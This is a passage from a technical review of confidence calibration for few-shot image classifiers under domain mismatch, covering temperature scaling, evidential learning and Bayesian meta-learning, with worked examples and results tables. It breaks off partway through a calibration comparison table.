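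In *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022) tested temperature scaling on ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs with 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity. They fitted one temperature on clean images and the mildest and most severe corruptions together. For one network, this did not improve calibration even on the domains used to fit the temperature, where the average per-domain ECE went from 6.9% to 7.0%.

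### Choosing the calibration tasks

The default is to fit the temperature on **validation tasks from the training domain**, which are already labeled, but this can be nearly useless under mismatch. A prototypical network that needs no correction on validation tasks gets a temperature of 1. If the classes of a new task have four times the variance, its confidence will still be 95% where it should be 68%. Even without a new domain, the temperature may be slightly too low, because accuracy on miniImageNet tends to be higher on validation tasks than on test tasks.

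A correction from one domain can still work in another. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (Dong, Jiang and Yang, 2026) derives the exact condition for this when the inputs change but the relationship between inputs and labels doesn't. At each level of confidence, the average true probability of being right must be the same in both domains. In the paper's example, a classifier reports 75% confidence at both $x = 1$ and $x = -1$, where the true probability is 50%. One domain has mostly negative inputs and the other mostly positive ones, but the same correction works in both. The images in the two domains therefore needn't look alike. However, checking the condition requires labels from the new domain.

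A better default is to use labelled tasks from several domains besides the training domain, such as public collections of satellite images, textures and insects. *Confidence Calibration for Domain Generalization under Covariate Shift* (2021) fits a single temperature on several equally weighted calibration domains, because a varied set is more likely to resemble a distant target. Fitting a temperature on each domain separately also shows how much the correction depends on the domain. If the temperatures range from 1.5 to 3, a raw confidence of 95% could be rescaled to anything from 88% to 73%.

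Calibrating on **labelled tasks from the target domain** addresses the mismatch directly. *PseudoCal* calls a temperature fitted on target labels the "Oracle" and treats it as an upper bound for methods without target labels. However, a single 5-way 5-shot calibration task with 15 queries per class requires 100 labelled images, in addition to the 25 in the user's own support set. The 100 images should show other classes, because labelled images of the user's own classes would usually be more useful as extra support examples.

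One calibration task isn't enough either. If overconfidence varies by nine points from task to task, as in the earlier example, an average over ten tasks with separate classes has a standard error of about three points. Those ten tasks require 50 classes and 1,000 images, and the user's own task can still differ from the average by nine points. Target labels can remove the error shared by all tasks in a domain, but not the error specific to one task. Published scores often benefit from far more labels than this. For example, Ke and colleagues tuned the temperature on 50 bird species before scoring their method on others.

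**Held-out support examples** come from the right task and need no new labels. The user can fit the temperature to the predictions from the previous section's check, which holds out one image of each class at a time. At five shots this requires five rounds of adaptation, which takes little compute for a prototypical network and a manageable amount for MAML. The method can't work at one shot, and at two shots the classifier learns from half its usual data. Under the earlier Gaussian model, the smaller support set makes the temperature a third too high at two shots but only 4% too high at five. Held-out support images also can't reveal support-query shift, because they come from the same conditions as the other support images.

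Noise is the bigger problem. With 25 predictions and 80% accuracy, the sampling error in the measured accuracy is about eight percentage points, and this error carries over to the corrected confidence. Mattei and Loureiro show that when every prediction is right, the log loss keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero, so the correction pushes confidence towards 100%. If the predictions are independent, a classifier with 95% accuracy gets all 25 right more than a quarter of the time. If the support images are used without being held out, a perfect score is almost certain because the classifier has just been fitted to their labels.

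Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024), in *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, fitted a temperature on 20 labelled examples from each test distribution. The ECE got worse in all three of their comparisons, in one case rising from 0.059 to 0.094. They chose the temperature that minimised the ECE on those 20 examples. An ECE measured on so few examples is mostly noise, so minimising the log loss might have done less harm.

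Mattei and Loureiro mention two safeguards. The first is to require $T \ge 1$, so that the correction can never raise confidence. The second is to regularise the fit, for instance by adding one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong one. In the constant-confidence example, five right answers out of five would then give a confidence of 6/7, or 86%, instead of 100%. It seems sensible to start from a temperature fitted on several other domains and depart from it only when the held-out support examples show a large disagreement, which for 25 predictions means a gap of about 16 points, or two standard errors.

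### Predicting the correction

Several methods learn how the right correction varies across known domains, then predict it for a new one without target labels. Multi-domain temperature scaling, by Yu and colleagues, is the simplest. It first fits a separate temperature $\hat{T}_k$ on each calibration domain $k$. It then attaches that temperature to the feature vector $\psi(x)$ of every image in the domain and fits a linear regression:

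$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_\theta \sum_k \sum_{x \in D_k}\bigl(\psi(x)^\top\theta - \hat{T}_k\bigr)^2$$

The temperature for a new image $x$ is $\psi(x)^\top\hat{\theta}$. The predicted class stays the same as long as the temperature is positive, but the regression does not guarantee this for very unusual images. More flexible regressions did little better.

Li and colleagues worked on a similar problem in language models, which can look well calibrated on a mixture of subjects but be badly calibrated on each one. They built 20,000 training slices by mixing subjects in random proportions, such as 80% biology and 20% history. They then trained a second language model to predict the main model's precision curve on each slice from 20 unlabelled questions. The curve gives the share of answers above each confidence threshold that are correct. The training loss penalised overestimates five times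 as heavily as underestimates.

We can use a precision curve to correct the confidence scores in a given range. Suppose the predicted precision is 90% for the 40 answers with confidence above 0.9, and 80% for the 100 answers above 0.8. The expected number of correct answers is then 36 above 0.9 and 80 above 0.8, which leaves 44 among the 60 answers between 0.8 and 0.9. Those 60 answers each get a corrected confidence of 44/60, or about 73%.

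The table shows average ECEs for both methods. The image results are for a 50-layer network on domains not used for calibration, and the language results are for new mixtures of subjects or text types.

| Test | Raw | One temperature for all domains | Learned correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted photographs (ImageNet-C) | 0.069 | 0.057 | 0.046 |
| Microscope images of cells | 0.262 | 0.138 | 0.053 |
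| Photographs of landmarks | 0.114 | 0.108 | 0.098 |
| Sentence pairs, PaLM2-Large | 0.059 | 0.057 | 0.045 |
| Exam questions, PaLM2-Large | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.053 |
| Exam questions, LLaMA-65B | 0.109 | 0.099 | 0.074 |

The improvement is largest on the cell images, where ECE is 62% lower than with a single temperature. Elsewhere it is 9% to 25% lower. Yu and colleagues also report the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each cell-image domain. After ordinary temperature scaling, this gap was 13.7 points, almost the same as the ECE of 13.8. The two can be this close only if nearly all the error within each domain is in the same direction, either overconfidence or underconfidence, and a better temperature for that domain can correct much of such an error.

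Most of these tests use new domains that are fairly similar to the calibration data. On ImageNet-C, the calibration data covered the lowest and highest severities, and the "unseen" domains were the three severities in between, with the same types of corruption. The language mixtures mostly recombined familiar subjects. Li and colleagues held out ten domains of sentence pairs entirely, but on those they measured how often the method found a threshold that achieved a target precision. For a target of 90%, it succeeded on 74% of the mixtures, compared with 63% for a single average curve. A theorem by Yu and colleagues is another reason for caution, since it guarantees good calibration only when the new domain resembles a mixture of the old ones.

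*Thermometer* (Shen, Das and colleagues, 2024) predicts one temperature for a whole task, which is closer to what a few-shot classifier needs. A small network turns the features of each unlabelled question into a number, and the average of those numbers is the task's temperature. The network learns from many labelled tasks, with a prior that favours temperatures near 1. In the paper's experiments on language models, one temperature per dataset worked better than one per question.

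The papers that introduced these learned corrections report no results on few-shot tasks. Yu and colleagues tested ordinary image classifiers with fixed classes, and the other two groups tested language models. The "few-shot" in Li and colleagues' title refers to the 20 unlabelled questions, not to learning new classes. Plain temperature scaling has few-shot results, including some for MetaQDA, a Bayesian classifier.

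The idea would be straightforward to adapt. One could find the best temperature for each calibration task, then fit a regression that predicts it from the within-class spread $\hat{v}$ of the support features. Under the Gaussian model, this spread determines the right temperature for a prototypical network. The method would need testing on held-out domains.

### Learning the amount of label smoothing

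In *Meta-Calibration*, Bohdal, Yang and Hospedales (2021) intervene during training instead, but their results also depend on the choice of calibration data. They use label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly uncertain targets. With $N$ classes and smoothing $\omega$, the target is $1 - \omega + \omega/N$ for the true class and $\omega/N$ for every other class. Choosing $\omega$ by hand is guesswork, so they learn it, and in one version they learn a separate value for each class.

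Gradient descent can't minimise the ECE on validation images, the obvious objective, because a tiny change in a logit usually leaves every prediction's bin and correctness unchanged, and occasionally changes one abruptly. Bohdal and colleagues replace both the binning and the correctness with smooth functions, so that a prediction belongs partly to several bins and can be partly correct. Training then alternates between improving the network on the smoothed training labels and adjusting $\omega$ to lower the smooth ECE on separate validation images.

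They tested this on CIFAR-10-C, which applies 19 types of corruption at five severities to small images of ten classes, giving 95 domains. They held out 22 of these for testing. The average ECE on the held-out domains was 13.8% when they tuned $\omega$ on clean validation images, and 9.4% when they corrupted the validation images using the other 73 domains. The training images were clean in both cases, so the improvement came from tuning on mismatched images.

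The comparison with other methods is less impressive. A hand-designed loss that used no corrupted images had an average ECE of 11.3%, and the best version of Meta-Calibration had an ECE of at least 36% on its worst domain. Two of the 22 held-out domains were only the most severe form of corruptions that appeared in tuning. Although the method borrows its alternating updates from meta-learning, the classifiers are ordinary ones with the same ten classes throughout.

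### Adding a few unrelated images

The broadest recent evidence comes from *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, which compares calibration methods on 420 models and eight tasks. The shifts are realistic, such as new scanners in mammography, new staining protocols for tissue samples and new locations for wildlife cameras. For single models, the most reliable way to improve calibration under shift was to add some images unrelated to the task to the calibration set. These were photographs of textures, even for medical classifiers, and about one for every ten ordinary images worked well.

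Ordinary temperature scaling with these extra images did at least as well as a more elaborate method designed for shifted data. When all the calibrators were fitted on data that included unrelated images, the differences between them weren't statistically significant. The choice of data therefore seems to matter more than the calibrator's formula, which agrees with the results of Bohdal and colleagues.

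Adding unrelated, randomly labelled images to the calibration set reduces overconfidence in new domains but worsens calibration on unshifted data. Suppose, as an invented example, that a two-class classifier reports 90% confidence on 1,000 familiar images and is right on 900 of them. We then add 100 unrelated images with random labels, on which it also reports 90% but is right half the time. Accuracy on the calibration set drops to 86%, and the fitted temperature lowers confidence to match. In a new domain where accuracy is 80%, overconfidence shrinks from ten points to about six, but on familiar images the classifier is now underconfident by about four. A similar trade-off appeared on several of the study's datasets, and in some cases calibration error on unshifted images rose substantially.

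That is probably a good trade for someone who expects mismatch. On a few-shot calibration task with 75 queries, it would mean adding seven or eight unrelated images to the query set. However, the study tested only ordinary and fine-tuned classifiers, so the best proportion for few-shot tasks is unknown. But for ensembles, which average the predictions of several models, unrelated images often made calibration worse. The best approach for ensembles under shift was to fit an ordinary temperature for each model before averaging.

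The study also compared five training losses. After rescaling, none was consistently better than the usual log loss. Without rescaling, label smoothing combined with a penalty on low-entropy (very confident) predictions gave models trained from scratch the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks.

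## Training the model to lower its confidence on mismatched tasks

A single temperature can't help much when only some tasks are mismatched. Kim and Yun argue that meta-training gives the model the wrong confidence by treating tasks with unrepresentative support images like all the others. During meta-training, their method measures the mismatch between the support and query sets and trains the model to be less confident on mismatched tasks.

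The method works with more than one algorithm. Kim and Yun's code includes TCMAML, which is based on MAML, a variant of TCMAML with "linear scaling", and TCProtoNet, which is based on prototypical networks. The code covers new classes from miniImageNet and from CUB, the shift from miniImageNet to CUB, and, optionally, corrupted tasks. In their abstract, Kim and Yun report that the training kept models from becoming indiscriminately confident and produced calibrated results without reducing accuracy, including under dataset shift. This establishes the direction of the effect but not its size.

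### Does equal treatment cause the problem?

Lee and colleagues had already objected that meta-learning treats all tasks equally, but their method changes how far the weights move on each task. Kim and Yun object to the model's confidence, and a small example shows where they are right.

Suppose that four-fifths of the training tasks are well matched and the classifier is right 90% of the time on them. On the other fifth it is right 60% of the time. All the tasks have two classes. If nothing in the classifier's calculation distinguishes the two kinds of task, the log loss is lowest when it always reports the average accuracy:

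$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.84$$

The model is then overconfident by 24 points on the mismatched tasks and underconfident by 6 on the rest, although it is perfectly calibrated on average.

A classifier that can tell matched tasks from mismatched ones can achieve a lower log loss. One that reports 90% confidence on matched tasks and 60% on mismatched ones has an average loss of 0.39, compared with 0.44 for one that always reports 84%. The problem is therefore the design of the standard prototypical network rather than the equal weighting of tasks. The network turns distances into probabilities at one fixed scale, so it can't act on the difference between tasks. Giving mismatched tasks less weight would make the overconfidence worse. If they counted half as much, the best constant confidence would rise to 87%, which is 27 points too high for mismatched tasks. A useful method has to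 lower confidence on those tasks specifically.

Fitting a temperature is a simpler way to lower confidence on every task. A fairer test of mismatch-aware training therefore first fits a temperature for each classifier on the same calibration tasks, then measures how much the gap between confidence and accuracy varies from task to task. In the example, the ordinary classifier's gaps have a standard deviation of 12 points. Mismatch-aware training should reduce this variation, which no temperature can do.

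Some evidence from neighbouring fields suggests that this variation matters. *DATS* (2025) studies classifiers that keep learning new classes over time, and finds that the best temperature varies among older tasks and falls for the most recent ones. Ideally, each task would be calibrated on its own validation set, but at deployment nobody knows which task an image belongs to. A few-shot classifier has an advantage here because it always has the current task's support set.

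*Calibration in One Go* (2026) compares training ordinary classifiers for calibration with rescaling their outputs afterwards. Its jointly trained model had a better Brier score than temperature scaling on 32 of 40 tasks from CelebA, a collection of face photographs. However, it was also more accurate on all 40, which by itself improves the Brier score.

### Measuring mismatch without query labels

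During meta-training, the query labels are available, so a program can compare each class's support images with query images of the same class. On a new task, the program has no query labels and, at best, has all the query images at once.

That is enough to detect some kinds of mismatch. Take a 5-way 5-shot task with 15 queries per class, and let $v$ be the average squared distance of an image's features from its class mean. If every query has shifted by the same vector $t$, for instance because the lighting changed, the expected squared distance between the average support feature and the average query feature is

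$$v\left(\frac{1}{25} + \frac{1}{75}\right) + \|t\|^2 \approx 0.053\,v + \|t\|^2$$

The first term is chance variation, so even a moderate shift is noticeable. The calculation assumes that each class has the same number of queries. If most queries are dogs, the two averages will differ even without a mismatch.

Other kinds of mismatch are undetectable by any method that works from unlabelled features, however it was trained. In a task with dogs and wolves, for example, 30% of the dog queries might have features just like the wolf support images, and 30% of the wolf queries might have features just like the dog ones. The unlabelled queries would form the same two clusters as before, with each query close to a prototype, so confidence would stay high while accuracy fell to 70% or below.

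A mismatch measure based on predicted labels tends to be too low on the tasks with the most errors, because each misclassified query counts as a close match to the wrong class. In the earlier two-class example where the class variance had quadrupled, the average squared distance from a query to its true class mean is 4 (in units of the original variance), but the average squared distance to the *nearest* mean is only 2.4.

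Researchers have tried several ways to work around the missing labels. *Distance-Based Learning from Errors for Confidence Calibration* (2019) trains an ordinary classifier with prototypes, so that its performance on an image depends on the image's distance to the true class centre. Since the true class is unknown at test time, a second model learns to estimate confidence from the training images that the classifier got wrong. Replacing the label with a prediction is sensible as long as mistakes on new images resemble mistakes on the training images, which is uncertain under distribution mismatch.

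*Uncertainty-based Network for Few-shot Image Classification* (2022) instead makes altered copies of each query, classifies them all, and computes the mutual information of the scores. In its usual form, this is the entropy $H$ of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions:

$$I = H\!\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m\right) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

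If two copies of an image get 90% confidence for opposite classes, $I$ is 0.37. If both get 95% for the same class, $I$ is zero, whether or not the answer is right. The measure detects predictions that change when the image is cropped or its colours are altered, but not a scale error that makes every copy equally overconfident. The method then uses these scores to weight each query when it updates the prototypes.

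Unlabelled queries can also be used to correct the prototypes. *Graph Few-Shot Learning via Adaptive Spectrum Experts and Cross-Set Distribution Calibration* (2025) moves each prototype using queries from dense regions of the feature space, weighting each query according to its distance from the prototype. This corrects the features but does not directly correct the model's confidence. Better prototypes may reduce overconfidence by raising accuracy, but moving a prototype closer to the queries can also make the model more confident about queries it already misclassified.

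### A new domain may not look mismatched

A mismatch between the support and query images within a task is different from a mismatch between training and test tasks. Bennequin and colleagues point out that earlier work on the second kind assumed that support and query images always come from the same distribution. They think this assumption rarely holds in practice, so their benchmarks include both kinds of mismatch.

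The distinction matters because a model could learn to be careful about one kind of mismatch and remain overconfident about the other. Suppose someone meta-trains a model on everyday objects and then applies it to chest X-rays, all from the same machine. The support and query images match each other, so $t$ is zero. If the X-ray classes have four times the variance of the training classes, the chance term $0.053\,v$ also quadruples, which a mismatch measure might detect. But a measure that divides by the spread of the features won't change, even though a prototypical network's log-odds are now four times too large. The earlier check of within-class spread reveals this error more directly and needs no queries.

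Training tasks also contain a narrow range of mismatch. In miniImageNet, the mismatch comes mostly from chance differences between the support and query images. Adding corrupted tasks widens the range, but only to the types of corruption chosen for training.

Kim and Yun included a change of domain in their tests, but the shift to birds is mild, since even an ordinary prototypical network trained on miniImageNet was well calibrated on bird images. Larger networks may be less well calibrated to begin with, but good calibration on birds is weak evidence of good calibration on X-rays or satellite images.

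### Evidential learning: counting evidence instead of comparing scores

The softmax uses only the differences between logits, whereas evidential learning also uses their overall level. Linghu, Lou and colleagues (2022) apply evidential learning to metric-based classifiers in *Bayesian Evidential Learning for Few-Shot Classification*.

The network's logit $\ell_k$ for each class becomes an amount of evidence $e_k$, which can't be negative. The evidence sets the parameters $\alpha_k$ of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. With $N$ classes,

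$$e_k = \exp(\ell_k), \qquad \alpha_k = e_k + 1, \qquad S = \sum_{k=1}^{N}\alpha_k, \qquad \hat{p}_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{N}{S}$$

The classifier reports $\hat{p}_k$, the average probability of class $k$ under this distribution. The number $u$ measures how little evidence there is in total. With no evidence, every $\alpha_k$ is 1, so all classes have equal probability and $u$ is 1.

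The table shows the effect of shrinking the evidence in a 5-way task while keeping its proportions the same. Each row has a tenth as much evidence as the row above, which is equivalent to subtracting 2.3 from every logit.

| Evidence for the five classes | Softmax confidence | Evidential confidence | $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| 2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
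| 0.2, 0.02, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.23 | 0.95 |

How much the evidential formula helps depends on where the errors come from. Suppose a cosine classifier has a scale of 10, and a query has a similarity of 0.1 to one prototype and −0.2 to the other four. A softmax gives a confidence of 0.83 and the evidential formula gives 0.45, which seems much more reasonable for an image that resembles nothing in the support set. If the similarities are 0.5 and 0.2 instead, the two formulas give 0.83 and 0.82. So a query that lands near the wrong prototype, as happens when classes spread out, gets nearly the same confidence as it would from a softmax.

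Linghu and colleagues train the network with the loss

$$L = \psi(S) - \psi(\alpha_y) + \lambda\, \text{KL}\bigl[\text{Dir}(\alpha)\,\|\,\text{Dir}(1,\dots,1)\bigr]$$

where $y$ is the true class. The digamma function $\psi$ is close to a logarithm for large numbers, so the first two terms behave much like the ordinary log loss. The last term penalises distance from a flat Dirichlet distribution, so evidence has a cost, and $\lambda$ sets the price.

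The method also combines two networks. An ordinary classifier is trained on all the base classes, then frozen, and supplies parameters $\alpha^P$. A copy of it goes through meta-training and supplies $\alpha^M$. The final parameters are $\alpha = \eta\,\alpha^P + \alpha^M$, where $\eta$ sets the weight of the pretrained network. This sum follows Bayes' rule if the two contributions are independent observations, which is doubtful because both networks start from the same weights and process the same image.

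Adding evidence always lowers $u$, even when the networks disagree. Suppose $\eta = 0.4$ and each network has 20 units of evidence, all for one class, but the two classes differ. The meta-trained network alone would have a confidence of 0.84 and a $u$ of 0.20. After fusion, confidence drops to 0.61, as it should, but $u$ also drops, to 0.14. This makes $u$ less reliable as a warning sign.

### Calibration results for evidential learning

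The two base methods tested are Meta-Baseline, which compares images with prototypes by cosine similarity, and DeepEMD, which compares them patch by patch. Each cell gives the ECE in percent on 5-way tasks, first without and then with evidential learning. In tieredImageNet and FC100, the test classes belong to different broad categories from the training classes, so these two datasets come closest to a real mismatch.

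| Method | Dataset | ECE, 1-shot | ECE, 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Baseline, 4 layers | miniImageNet | 0.45 → 0.11 | 14.69 → 3.59 |
| Meta-Baseline, 4 layers | tieredImageNet | 8.11 → 1.70 | 25.32 → 16.21 |
| DeepEMD | miniImageNet | 1.65 → 1.61 | 2.19 → 2.03 |
| DeepEMD | CIFAR-FS | 1.52 → 1.30 | 2.40 → 1.72 |
| DeepEMD | CUB | 0.98 → 0.43 | 1.90 → 0.71 |
| DeepEMD | tieredImageNet | 1.42 → 1.23 | 3.65 → 3.78 |
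| DeepEMD | FC100 | 11.95 → 11.76 | 3.98 → 5.41 |

Calibration improved in 12 of the 14 comparisons. Both exceptions are 5-shot results on the datasets with the larger gap between training and test classes. Accuracy changed less, rising by 0.5 to 1.9 points for Meta-Baseline. The changes for DeepEMD ranged from −0.1 to 0.6 points and mostly fell within the confidence intervals.

Linghu and colleagues write that they average the ECE over test episodes, but their smallest figures are too low to be averages of per-episode scores and almost certainly come from predictions pooled across episodes.

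Evidential learning probably produced its largest improvements by making classifiers more confident. On tieredImageNet, the plain Meta-Baseline network is 51.2% accurate with one shot and 68.6% with five. If its calibration error is all underconfidence, subtracting the ECE from accuracy gives a mean confidence of 43.1% with one shot and 43.3% with five, so confidence barely changed as accuracy rose. If the error were all overconfidence, mean confidence would have jumped from 59% to 94%, which is hard to believe. The same subtraction on miniImageNet gives 47.5% and 49.2%.

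A further test with a 12-layer Meta-Baseline network supports the same conclusion. On 1-shot tieredImageNet tasks, its ECE was 8.7% with the ordinary loss, 11.7% with the evidential loss alone (without the pretrained network's evidence) and 13.7% with label smoothing. Label smoothing normally lowers confidence, so the network was probably already underconfident on these tasks. On miniImageNet, both the evidential loss alone and label smoothing improved the ECE slightly.

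The pretrained evidence seems to have both benefits and drawbacks. Linghu and colleagues found that a smaller $\eta$ was better for calibration, although some prior evidence helped accuracy at the lower values of $\lambda$. They also tried adding the pretrained network's evidence only at test time. On 5-shot miniImageNet tasks, this gave an ECE of 1.2%, compared with 2.7% for the full method, at nearly the same accuracy. On tieredImageNet, the full method had the lower ECE, 11.3% against 14.2%.

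None of these experiments tests the model on a new domain. This is the biggest gap for this topic, because evidential learning is expected to help mainly by assigning low evidence to unfamiliar images.

### What sets the amount of evidence?

There is a more basic objection to evidential uncertainty, which follows from the loss function. Linghu and colleagues show that for a query with a given label, the loss is lowest when the true class has evidence $1/\lambda$ and the other classes have none. The loss is linear in the label, so the same calculation works for a query whose class is truly uncertain. If class $k$ has a true probability of $q_k$, the best parameters are

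$$\alpha_k = 1 + \frac{q_k}{\lambda}$$

The $q_k$ add up to 1, so the total evidence is $1/\lambda$ for every query. At $\lambda = 0.04$, one of the values tested, an image whose class is obvious and an image equally likely to belong to either of two classes should both get 25 units of evidence and a $u$ of 0.17. On tasks like the training tasks, a perfectly trained network's $u$ would therefore reflect the choice of $\lambda$ and carry no information about the image.

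The reported probabilities still vary, but they are too flat. In a 5-way task they become

$$\hat{p}_k = \frac{q_k + \lambda}{1 + 5\lambda}$$

so at $\lambda = 0.04$ a true probability of 1 becomes 0.87, and 0.7 becomes 0.62. That resembles label smoothing with a fixed amount of smoothing. It may happen to offset the overconfidence of a new domain, but $\lambda$ would need tuning on suitable tasks, just like a temperature.

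The loss does not specify how much evidence the network should produce on unfamiliar tasks, so the amount depends on how the network extrapolates. A cosine classifier may well produce low similarities to every prototype, as in the example above, and the evidence then falls without any training to lower it. But a network that produces large logits for unfamiliar inputs will produce high evidence for them.

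Pandey and Yu (2022) make a reasonable case for the approach in *Multidimensional Belief Quantification*, arguing that accurately trained evidential models can identify where uncertainty comes from. In a five-class task, the top probability is 0.47 both when two classes have 20 units of evidence each and when a single class has 2.5 units, with none for the other classes. But $u$ is 0.11 in the first case, where the evidence conflicts, and 0.67 in the second, where there is hardly any. More labelled examples are more likely to help in the second case. An evidential classifier also needs only one forward pass, while LLAMA, a Bayesian version of MAML, has to approximate a very large covariance matrix, which they note may not scale to large networks.

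Their main application is choosing which tasks to label, using a belief measure that gives a lower bound on a task's unknown uncertainty. This only requires the measure to rank tasks roughly correctly. The objection about the total evidence matters more when the probabilities are taken at face value, and it depends on "accurately trained" meaning more than a low value of this loss. A practitioner can check the ranking on a few held-out domains. If $u$ isn't clearly higher on satellite images, for example, than on ordinary test classes, it won't be of much use for detecting mismatch on the real target.

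### Similarities with a learned variance

Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Few-Shot Image Classification*, put the uncertainty one step earlier. They treat the similarity between query $i$ and prototype $j$ as a random quantity with a normal distribution:

$$s_{ij} \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_{ij}, \sigma_{ij}^2)$$

The mean $\mu_{ij}$ is the usual similarity score. To estimate $\sigma_{ij}$, the method splits the two feature vectors into 32 groups of features and computes a cosine similarity for each group. A small graph network then takes these similarities for all the prototypes together and outputs one standard deviation per prototype, because an image may be easy to compare with one class and hard with another.

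During training, the method draws the similarities $T$ times, applies the softmax to each draw and averages the results. The loss is the negative logarithm of the average for the true class:

$$L = -\log\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{e^{s_{iy,t}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij,t}}}\right)$$

Averaging the probability over draws of the similarities lowers confidence when their variance is large. For example, a two-class query with log-odds of 2.94 has a confidence of 95%. If the two similarities are drawn independently, each with a standard deviation of 2, the average probability falls to about 81%.

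On 1-shot tasks, accuracy rose by 1.1 points on miniImageNet, 1.4 on tieredImageNet, 1.7 on CIFAR-FS and 1.8 on FC100. Most of the confidence intervals, based on 1,000 test tasks, are between ±0.6 and ±0.9 points, so the miniImageNet gain alone isn't conclusive, but accuracy rose on all four datasets and in the 5-shot results too. Modelling the comparison also worked better than modelling the query alone. The query-only version scored 63.3% on miniImageNet and 72.1% on CIFAR-FS, about the same as the baseline's 63.1% and 72.4%, while the full method reached 64.2% and 74.1%. But the variance estimator needed both stages of training. When Zhang and colleagues added it only during meta-training, 5-shot accuracy on FC100 fell from 56.2% to 53.2%.

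The experiments measure accuracy but include no ECE, Brier score or mean confidence. The method may harm calibration because, to avoid extra computation, it discards the variance estimator at test time and classifies with the means alone. If training has made the averaged probabilities correct, the query in the example has a true probability of about 81%, but the classifier assigns it 95% without the averaging. The method could therefore create 14 points of overconfidence while making the classifier more accurate. Whether it does depends on how large the learned variances are.

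Keeping the estimator at test time would be an easy fix for tasks that resemble the training tasks, since averaging a few dozen softmax draws takes very little compute compared with running the image network. It would help less in a new domain, because the graph network learned its variances from pairs of everyday images and nothing in the loss makes it output larger variances for lung X-rays. Testing the classifier on a held-out domain with and without the averaging would show how much the averaging reduces overconfidence there.

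## Averaging over many plausible classifiers

A support set of 25 images leaves many classifiers plausible. They all label the support images correctly but give different labels to some of the queries. Methods such as MAML keep only one of these classifiers, while Bayesian methods keep many and average their predictions, which lowers confidence on the queries where the predictions differ.

Let $w$ be the weights of a classifier and $S$ the support set. The averaged prediction, called the predictive integral, is

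$$p(y \mid x, S) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid S)\, dw, \qquad p(w \mid S) \propto p(S \mid w)\, p(w)$$

The prior $p(w)$ gives the plausibility of each classifier before anyone has seen the support set. Multiplying it by $p(S \mid w)$, the probability that the classifier assigns to the support labels, yields the posterior $p(w \mid S)$.

Suppose that only two classifiers, A and B, are plausible for telling dogs from wolves, and that they are equally plausible. Both give the first query a 95% chance of being a dog, so the average is 95%. For the second query, A gives 95% and B gives 10%, so the average is

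$$0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.10 = 0.525$$

A method that kept only A would give 95% for both queries. If A were three times as plausible as B, the average for the second query would be 74%.

Averaging can only push confidence in one direction. If classifier $m$ has posterior weight $\pi_m$ and gives class $k$ the probability $p_m(k)$, then

$$\max_k \sum_m \pi_m\, p_m(k) \;\le\; \sum_m \pi_m \max_k p_m(k)$$

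The averaged prediction is therefore never more confident than the separate classifiers are on average. Unless accuracy changes too, this improves calibration when the classifiers are overconfident and worsens it when they are already underconfident.

Averaging also guarantees calibrated probabilities, but only if tasks are drawn from the prior and the model of the labels is correct. The averaged probability of "dog" then equals the fraction of tasks in which the query is a dog, among all tasks that could have produced this support set and query. In few-shot learning the prior comes from meta-training, so the guarantee covers only tasks like the training tasks.

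### Distributions over network weights

The integral has no closed form for a neural network, so every method that works with weights approximates it. Nguyen and colleagues compare MAML with four methods that keep more than one set of adapted weights:

- **Bayesian MAML** adapts several copies of the network, called particles, at the same time. The update pulls each copy towards weights that fit the support set and pushes the copies away from each other, so that they don't all end up in the same place. With one particle it is ordinary MAML.
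- **PLATIPUS** has a distribution over the starting weights. Adaptation moves the mean of that distribution but leaves its variance alone, and each sampled starting point leads to one set of adapted weights.
- **Amortised Bayesian meta-learning** gives every weight a normal distribution and adapts it to the support set. It then trains the shared prior on the support and query sets together.
- **VAMPIRE**, which is Nguyen and colleagues' own method, also gives every weight a normal distribution and adapts both its mean and its variance. It trains the prior on the query predictions only, as MAML does.

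VAMPIRE starts from a learned prior $p_\theta(w)$ and takes five gradient steps on the parameters $\lambda$ of the task's own distribution $q_\lambda(w)$. The steps reduce

$$\mathbb{E}_{w \sim q_\lambda}\bigl[-\log p(S \mid w)\bigr] + \beta\, \text{KL}\bigl[q_\lambda(w)\,\|\,p_\theta(w)\bigr]$$

The first term is the usual support loss, averaged over the distribution, and the second penalises distance from the prior. Unlike MAML's support loss, their sum has a minimum even when the support images are perfectly separable, because the penalty grows with the square of the mean's distance from its prior value. After the five steps, VAMPIRE draws ten sets of weights and averages their predictions.

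The strength of the penalty is a choice, however. Bayes' rule corresponds to $\beta = 1$, but Nguyen and colleagues used 0.1 for classification. With the support loss summed over images, as in their formula, this is equivalent to counting every support label ten times, which gives a narrower distribution than Bayes' rule. Snell and Zemel also found that such weights mattered for their version of amortised Bayesian meta-learning. They settled on 0.01 with a loss averaged over images, which for 25 support images is equivalent to counting each label four times. The penalty's weight therefore affects confidence somewhat as a temperature does, and someone has to choose it using a set of tasks.

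Ten draws may also be too few. Suppose that, for a two-class query, half of the plausible classifiers give 95% probability to one class and half give 95% to the other. The true average is 50%. Ten random draws usually split unevenly, and the predicted class is the one favored by more draws, so mean confidence is about 61%. A hundred draws would lower it to 54%. Nguyen and colleagues kept the number at ten because of GPU memory, but that limit matters mostly during training. At test time a program can draw the adapted weights one set at a time and keep only the running average of the predictions.

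### The test on 15,504 tasks

Nguyen and colleagues measured calibration on miniImageNet with one support image per class. They tested on all 15,504 possible sets of five classes from the 20 test classes. All the methods used the same network architecture and number of gradient steps. Bayesian MAML used eight particles, and the other three Bayesian methods used ten samples.

| Method | ECE | MCE |
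|---|---|---|
| MAML | 0.041 | 0.124 |
| PLATIPUS | 0.032 | 0.108 |
| Amortised Bayesian meta-learning | 0.026 | 0.058 |
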